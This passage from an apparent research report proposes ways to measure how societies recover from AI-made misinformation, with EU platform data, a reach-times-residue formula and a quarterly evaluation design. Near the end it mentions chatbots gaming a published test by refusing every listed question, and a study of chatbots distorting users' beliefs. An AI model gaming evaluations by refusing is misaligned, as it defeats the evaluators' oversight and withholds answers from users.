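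Singh (2025), in *Epistemic Destabilization*, proposes an early warning for institutions that check claims, such as journals and courts. It compares the growth of their checking capacity, C, with the growth of the material they have to check, V:

R(t) = dC/dt − dV/dt

If R stays negative for several periods, material is arriving faster and faster relative to the capacity to check it. Singh's other warning signs are less varied language, overloaded reviewers, and growing reuse of phrases and citations that nobody can trace to a source. The paper states in advance which results would count against the theory, but it analyses no data.

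R can mislead because it depends only on growth rates, not on levels. Suppose a journal can review 1,000 papers a month and receives 400. If monthly submissions grow by 20 each month and capacity by 10, R is −10, although submissions won't exceed capacity for five years. If another journal receives 2,000 papers a month and can review only 1,000, half go unreviewed, yet R is positive whenever capacity is growing faster than submissions. The share of material that nobody checks would be a better warning sign, though it still wouldn't show how quickly errors get corrected.

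### The European Union's indicators

The most detailed proposal comes from the European Digital Media Observatory (EDMO), an EU-funded network of researchers and fact-checkers. It was written for the EU's Code of Practice on Disinformation, in which large platforms promised to limit false content. Nenadić, Brogi and colleagues (2024), in *Structural Indicators of the Code of Practice on Disinformation*, asked for data on:

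- the average wait before a post is selected for fact-checking;
- the average time the fact-check takes;
- the average time until the platform acts, and the share of posts on which it acts;
- the reach of false posts before and after that action.

Another proposal is to test how well panels of citizens recognise false information. Together, the proposed measures would come close to measuring authentication and correction latency. They wouldn't show how many of the people exposed to false information saw the correction, and the average times would leave out posts that nobody checked.

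The pilots have measured much less than this. The first, by the company TrustLab in 2023, covered two indicators (how common false posts were and who spread them) in Poland, Slovakia and Spain. The platforms paid for it, and according to EDMO it had little time or money. EDMO's *The first pilot measurement of structural indicators published* explains that TrustLab measured the share of false posts in search results for keywords linked to disinformation. This shows what people find when they look for such claims, which may differ greatly from what they see in their feeds.

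A later round used a sample three times as large and recorded whether platforms had visibly acted on each post. According to the Code of Practice on Disinformation (2024), platforms had taken no visible action on 95% of the posts containing misinformation. Recording visible action is the closest the pilots have come to measuring correction, but it probably understates what platforms do, because researchers can't sample posts that have already been removed or see when a platform has quietly reduced a post's visibility.

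The fact-checking organisation Science Feedback and its partners have since run two larger rounds. *Measuring the State of Online Disinformation in Europe* (2025) covered the spring of 2025, and *Second Measurement of the State of Online Disinformation in Europe* (2026) covered October 2025. For the second round, they collected 3.3 million posts from France, Poland, Slovakia and Spain. They then drew 500 posts per platform in each country, with a post that had 1 million views being 100 times as likely to be drawn as one that had 10,000. Professional fact-checkers labelled the drawn posts.

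| Platform | False or misleading posts (95% interval) | Including borderline and abusive posts | AI-made share of false or misleading posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| TikTok | 25.0% (22.6–27.5) | 43.2% | 24% |
| Facebook | 14.9% (13.2–16.8) | 33.6% | 7% |
| YouTube | 12.3% (10.6–13.9) | 27.0% | 19% |
| X | 10.6% (9.0–12.2) | 31.8% | 4.4% |
| Instagram | 7.7% (6.5–9.2) | 16.2% | 2.6% |
| LinkedIn | 1.0% (0.5–1.5) | 4.1% | 0% |

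TikTok's share of false or misleading posts rose from about 20% in the first round, and YouTube's from about 8.5%, while the other platforms' shares stayed fairly stable. These percentages cover only posts on five contested subjects, not everything people see on the platforms. The posts were found by keyword search, and half of the keywords were ambiguous or typical of misinformation. The AI-made share counts only images and videos, because AI-written text is too hard to recognise by eye.

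Only 16.5% of the AI-made false posts carried a visible AI label. The platform figures (14% for TikTok, 1.8% for Facebook and 0.9% for YouTube) are probably each platform's contribution to that total, since they add up to almost exactly 16.5%. They can't be separate labelling rates, because the overall rate couldn't be higher than the rate on every platform.

These two rounds show that independent researchers can repeat a measurement across six platforms, even though only LinkedIn supplied the random sample they requested. The indicators measure contamination, but not the correction of false posts or what people believe afterwards.

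### What developers and governments publish

It is unclear whether any AI developer or government institute regularly measures recovery. The figures they are known to publish describe other things. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) examined 186 reports that developers issued with their models and 248 later sources. Developers wrote little about subjects such as bias, privacy and environmental impact, and told interviewers that such disclosures had low priority unless they helped a product's adoption or a rule required them. The study covered properties of the models, not their effects on society, so it doesn't show whether developers measure those effects. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), which scores developers on openness, lists the use and impact of released models among the subjects they disclose least.

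*Who's in Charge?* (2026), an analysis of chatbot conversations, has the closest figure from real use. It found evidence that the AI had actually distorted the user's view of reality in 0.048% of conversations. At that rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have 48,000 such cases daily. This figure measures how often new errors occur. Measuring recovery would also require following the users to find out whether anyone later corrected those errors.

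In *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind and Google Research treat the measurement of "collective epistemic health" as an open problem. They suggest simulating a social network of AI agents before a product's release. One test would be how the network notices an attempt to delete the evidence of a historical event and repairs the damage. This would produce a recovery time, but only for a society of simulated people. They also suggest using real-world data to see how a new AI agent affects stores of knowledge. The survival time of errors on Wikipedia would be a natural measure of this effect.

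The Societal Resilience Team at Britain's AI Security Institute monitors how people and organisations use advanced AI. In *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework*, Gandhi, Cihon and colleagues (2025) describe indicators of how vulnerable a country is to AI-related attacks and how well it could cope and adapt. They tried the indicators on Australia, but only for cyber, chemical and biological attacks. They struggled to judge whether Australia was resilient enough because they had no agreed ideal or comparable scores for other countries. A new recovery measure would have the same problem in its first year.

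Two international reviews describe the field as undeveloped. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls efforts to build resilience to AI "uneven and largely untested". *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) finds large gaps in the practical monitoring of AI's spread and effects.

### Six tests for a measure

A measure that works in one study may still be unsuitable for a regular evaluation of a whole society. Six tests help to sort the candidates:

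1. **Validity:** the figure improves only if the record or people's beliefs recover.
2. **Population coverage:** the result applies to most people or most of the record.
3. **Attribution:** researchers can separate the effect of generative AI from other causes.
4. **Repeatability:** another team using the same method would get a similar result.
5. **Resistance to gaming:** a company or government can't easily improve the figure without improving recovery.
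6. **Cost:** a public body could afford to repeat the measurement regularly.

In the table, "yes" means that a measure passes the test. These are judgements based on the evidence so far, and better access to data would change several of them.

| Measure | Validity | Coverage | Attribution | Repeatability | Gaming | Cost | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time to authentication | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | No | A verdict alone informs nobody, and hard items take expert time |
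| Correction latency, with the share never corrected | Partly | Partly | Partly | Yes | No | Yes | X publishes exact times, but a platform can favour easy cases |
| Correction reach | Partly | No | Partly | Partly | No | No | Platforms hold the data, and private exposure is invisible |
| Residual belief | Yes | Partly | Partly | Partly | Yes | Partly | It measures belief directly, but results vary with the claims chosen |
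| Survival time in written records | Yes | Partly | Partly | Yes | Partly | Yes | Page histories are public, but undiscovered errors are missing |
| Repeat rate in AI answers | Partly | Partly | Yes | Partly | No | Yes | The error comes from an AI, but companies can block known questions |
| Sensitivity to true and false items | Yes | Yes | No | Partly | Yes | Partly | Surveys can cover everyone, but many things affect belief |
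| Time to resolve false denials | Partly | Partly | No | Partly | Partly | Partly | People denied genuine evidence before AI existed |
| Prevalence of false posts (EU indicator) | No | Yes | Partly | Yes | Partly | No | It measures contamination, and people must label thousands of posts |

No measure meets every criterion. Surveys of belief cover the population well but reveal little about AI's role, since elections, wars and news coverage also change what people believe. Tests of chatbot answers show with certainty that an AI gave a false answer, but not how many people received or believed it.

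Correction reach is the weakest of these measures, partly because people can inflate it. CREST's *Estimating the effects on the UK of state information influence and interference* points out that automated accounts may inflate reach counts, and that platforms and users both profit from looking popular. A thousand bots loading a correction page would raise the correction's measured reach without informing anyone.

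Lai and colleagues distinguish sprawling systems, such as a whole society, from more controlled ones, such as a court or hospital, which keep good records and have fewer outside influences. This distinction helps in deciding where to start. Scientific references are closer to the controlled kind because they can be checked against databases and compared with a baseline from before chatbots. An evaluation could therefore produce reliable results on invented references years before it could on public belief.

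### Combining reach and residual belief

Reach and residual belief can be multiplied to estimate how much of a false claim's effect a correction removes among everyone exposed:

Overall recovery = correction reach × (1 − residue)

In the mayor example, the forged recording raised belief in the bribe from 5% to 40%, and the residue was 29%. If the correction reaches 10% of the people exposed, overall recovery is 0.10 × 0.71, or about 7%, and belief among everyone exposed falls only from 40% to 37.5%.

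The change is even smaller among all adults. If one in five heard the recording, overall belief falls from 12% to 11.5%. A poll of 1,000 people has a margin of error of about two points here, so it would probably miss the effect.

The formula assumes that people who don't see the correction keep their beliefs. Suppose instead that they lose 20% of their excess belief. Overall recovery is then 0.10 × 0.71 + 0.90 × 0.20, or about 25%. How much of this recovery the correction caused depends on why the others changed their minds. If they heard about the correction from friends, it caused all of the recovery. If everyone would have lost 20% of their excess belief anyway through forgetting, the correction added only 0.10 × (0.71 − 0.20), or about 5 percentage points.

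The other main assumption is that the correction reaches a random selection of the people exposed. If it doesn't, the formula needs another factor:

Overall recovery = correction reach × (1 − residue) × (excess belief among people reached / excess belief among all exposed)

With the same 10% reach and 29% residue, the result depends heavily on who sees the correction:

| Belief in the bribe among people reached, before the correction | Overall recovery |
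|---|---|
| 12% (mostly people who doubted it already) | 1.4% |
| 40% (the same as everyone exposed) | 7% |
| 75% (mostly believers) | 14% |

Articles challenging claims of election fraud seem to fit the first row best, because Trump supporters were less likely than Biden supporters to see them. Notifications to people who liked or reposted a false claim may fit the last row, since those people probably believed it more often than other viewers did. Believers may also be harder to persuade, which would raise their residue above 29%.

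The result also needs a measurement date. If the correction loses half its effect in a week and the false claim loses none, the 7% falls to about 3.6%.

### A quarterly evaluation

A practical evaluation could combine five parts, all based on the same random sample of incidents.

**Incidents.** Each quarter, investigators register 200 AI-made false items and 200 other false items with similar dates and topics. They follow each item for 30 days and record when it appeared, when somebody authenticated it and when a correction became visible. The main result is the share corrected within 72 hours, which can be calculated even if most items are never corrected.

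**Survey experiment.** The researchers randomly draw 40 false claims from these incidents, and each of 3,000 adults judges ten of them. For each claim a person judges, the researchers randomly assign that person to the never-exposed, exposed or corrected group, which gives 250 people per group for each claim. Everyone sees the corrections at the end.

**True control items.** The same people judge ten of 40 true claims, so that a rise in general distrust doesn't pass for recovery.

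For the **browsing panel**, the same adults agree to share their browsing records, which show who came across a sampled claim in everyday life and who also saw its correction.

Software queries five chatbots about the 40 false claims, collecting 100 answers per claim from each chatbot on each test date. It continues to query them about old claims in later quarters.

To find out how small a change such samples can detect, researchers can use a standard approximation:

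Smallest detectable change ≈ 2.8 × √(2 × p × (1 − p) / n)

Here p is the expected share and n is the number of independent cases in each quarter. The factor of 2.8 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real change at the usual 5% significance level. If 30% of items get a correction within 72 hours, 200 items per quarter are enough to detect a change of about 13 percentage points.

| Part | Result | Assumed level | Smallest detectable change between two quarters |
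|---|---|---|---|
| 200 AI-made incidents | Corrected within 72 hours | 30% | 13 points |
| Survey with 40 false claims | Residue | 29% | 13 points |
| Survey with 40 true claims | Belief in true claims | 70% | 10 points with new claims, 3 with the same ones |
| Browsing panel, about 130 people exposed | Correction reach | 10% | 10 points |
| One chatbot, 40 claims | Claims it has stopped repeating after four weeks | 50% | 31 points |

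The two survey rows allow for differences between claims as well as between people, assuming that the residue typically varies by 20 points from claim to claim and belief in true claims by 15. The differences between claims matter more than the number of people. If all 3,000 adults judged the same ten false claims, the survey would collect as many answers but could detect only changes in the residue of about 25 points or more. Asking about the same true claims every quarter removes most of the variation between claims, but those claims become steadily less useful as a test as the news ages.

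The estimate of reach is the weakest part of the evaluation. The table is based on the assumption that 4.4% of the panel encounter one of the sampled claims, the same share that had read a debunked article in the 2016 browsing study. At that rate, an estimated reach of 10% would have a margin of error of about five percentage points. In the mayor example, this error alone would put overall recovery between 3.5% and 11%. Platform records would improve the evaluation more than a larger survey would.

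Attributing a change to AI takes more data than detecting it, because evaluators must also compare the change in AI-made items with the change in other items. This raises the smallest detectable difference between consecutive quarters from 13 points to 18. Comparing a full year with the previous one lowers the threshold to about 9. The evaluation could therefore detect a sudden collapse in correction within months, but might need several years to detect a gradual decline. It would still need the causal methods described earlier to detect whether AI-made items impair the correction of other items.

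Finding the AI-made items also takes a lot of work. Science Feedback's results imply that researchers have to draw at least 17 random posts on TikTok to find one AI-made false post, and at least 214 on X. Collecting 200 such posts from X alone would mean checking about 43,000. It would take less work to have software screen a large random sample, then have people check everything it flags, plus a random share of the rest to estimate how much the software misses.

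If each incident takes six hours to investigate and follow, 400 incidents need about five full-time investigators. Nenadić and colleagues call EU-wide indicators "a costly exercise" and recommend measuring them twice a year, with extra rounds during elections, wars and emergencies. Two rounds a year with 400 AI-made items each would take the same work as four with 200. The larger rounds could detect changes as small as 9 points, compared with 13 for the smaller ones, but the results would come later.

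### Trade-offs and targets

A single index of the health of the factual record can hide trade-offs, though governments and journalists may want one. An overall recovery of 7% could mean that a convincing correction reached 10% of the people exposed and needs wider distribution, or that an unconvincing one reached 71% and needs a better explanation. An index that added up several measures could also rise while people lost faith in true news, if false beliefs fell faster.

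Publishing all the results separately avoids this, but it lets a company or minister quote whichever one improved. The evaluators can limit this by naming the main measures before they collect data. It makes sense to combine measures only when their product is meaningful, as it is for reach and residue, and to publish the individual measures alongside the product.

A more serious problem is that people change their behaviour once a measure becomes a target. A platform judged on its average correction time could correct many trivial posts quickly and ignore the difficult ones. A chatbot company could make its product refuse every question on a published list, as Bing's summaries did after NPR's test. Singh acknowledges the same risk for the warning signs in *Epistemic Destabilization*.

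A platform can improve its results by correcting only the easy cases, and a chatbot can do so by not answering instead of rejecting a false claim. Evaluators can detect these tactics by also measuring the share of posts never corrected and the share of answers that reject a false claim. They can make both tactics harder by keeping the sampled incidents and half of the chatbot questions secret until the end of the quarter, but outsiders can't check the sample until the evaluators release it.

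The evaluators also need to be independent. Nenadić and colleagues see a conflict of interest when the companies that signed the Code evaluate their own success. They suggest several years of secure funding, possibly from a common fund that the companies pay into or from fines under the EU's Digital Services Act. A common fund would still need rules that stop companies from withdrawing after a bad result. Fines would make the evaluators' budget depend on how many violations regulators find.

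### Who decides what is true

Every measure of recovery depends on someone judging that a claim is false. Critics can reasonably object that an official evaluation would give whoever makes that judgement too much power. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) argues that evaluation is never neutral, and that poor metrics can strengthen dominant norms instead of revealing the values at stake.

In the EU results, how X compares with YouTube depends on which posts are counted. X looks slightly better when only false or misleading posts count (10.6% against 12.3%), but worse when borderline and abusive posts are included (31.8% against 27.0%). Borderline posts support a misleading story without stating anything clearly false, so reasonable people will often disagree about them.

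Existing projects differ in who makes this decision. EDMO's proposal would let each platform use its own definition of disinformation for part of the data, so a company could improve its figures by defining the term narrowly. Science Feedback relied on professional fact-checkers. In each country, one labelled every post and a second independently reviewed 100 of the 500 from each platform. They discussed their disagreements, and the published intervals account for them. This addresses differences between two fact-checkers, but not the complaint that fact-checkers as a group are biased in the same direction.

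Community Notes avoids a central judge, but the Los Angeles case shows that its raters may not reach the agreement it requires, even about a vote count. An evaluation that used the same rule would leave out many of the claims where the shared record is most disputed.

Marchal and colleagues see a shared base of verifiable knowledge as a possible goal, but note that standards of evidence and authority differ between cultures. At a minimum, they recommend agreeing on procedure, with systems that are transparent, accountable, open to revision and not controlled by one organisation.

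Evaluators can address much of the objection by limiting their main results to questions with checkable answers, such as whether a recording is forged, whether a cited paper exists or what an official count says. Separate panels with different political views could then label the items independently and publish their evidence. Suppose the panels agree that 340 of 400 items are false and disagree about the other 60. If 102 of the agreed items are corrected within 72 hours, the rate is 30%. If 3 of the disputed items are also corrected in that time, counting all 400 items lowers the rate to about 26%. The evaluators can publish both rates, and any conclusion that holds for both doesn't depend on which panel was right.

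This narrower standard leaves out misleading arguments built from true facts, which may do more harm than forgeries. It also doesn't work when the panels disagree about most of the sample, as they might during a bitter election. In that case the evaluators would have to publish the number of disputed items instead of a recovery rate for that quarter.
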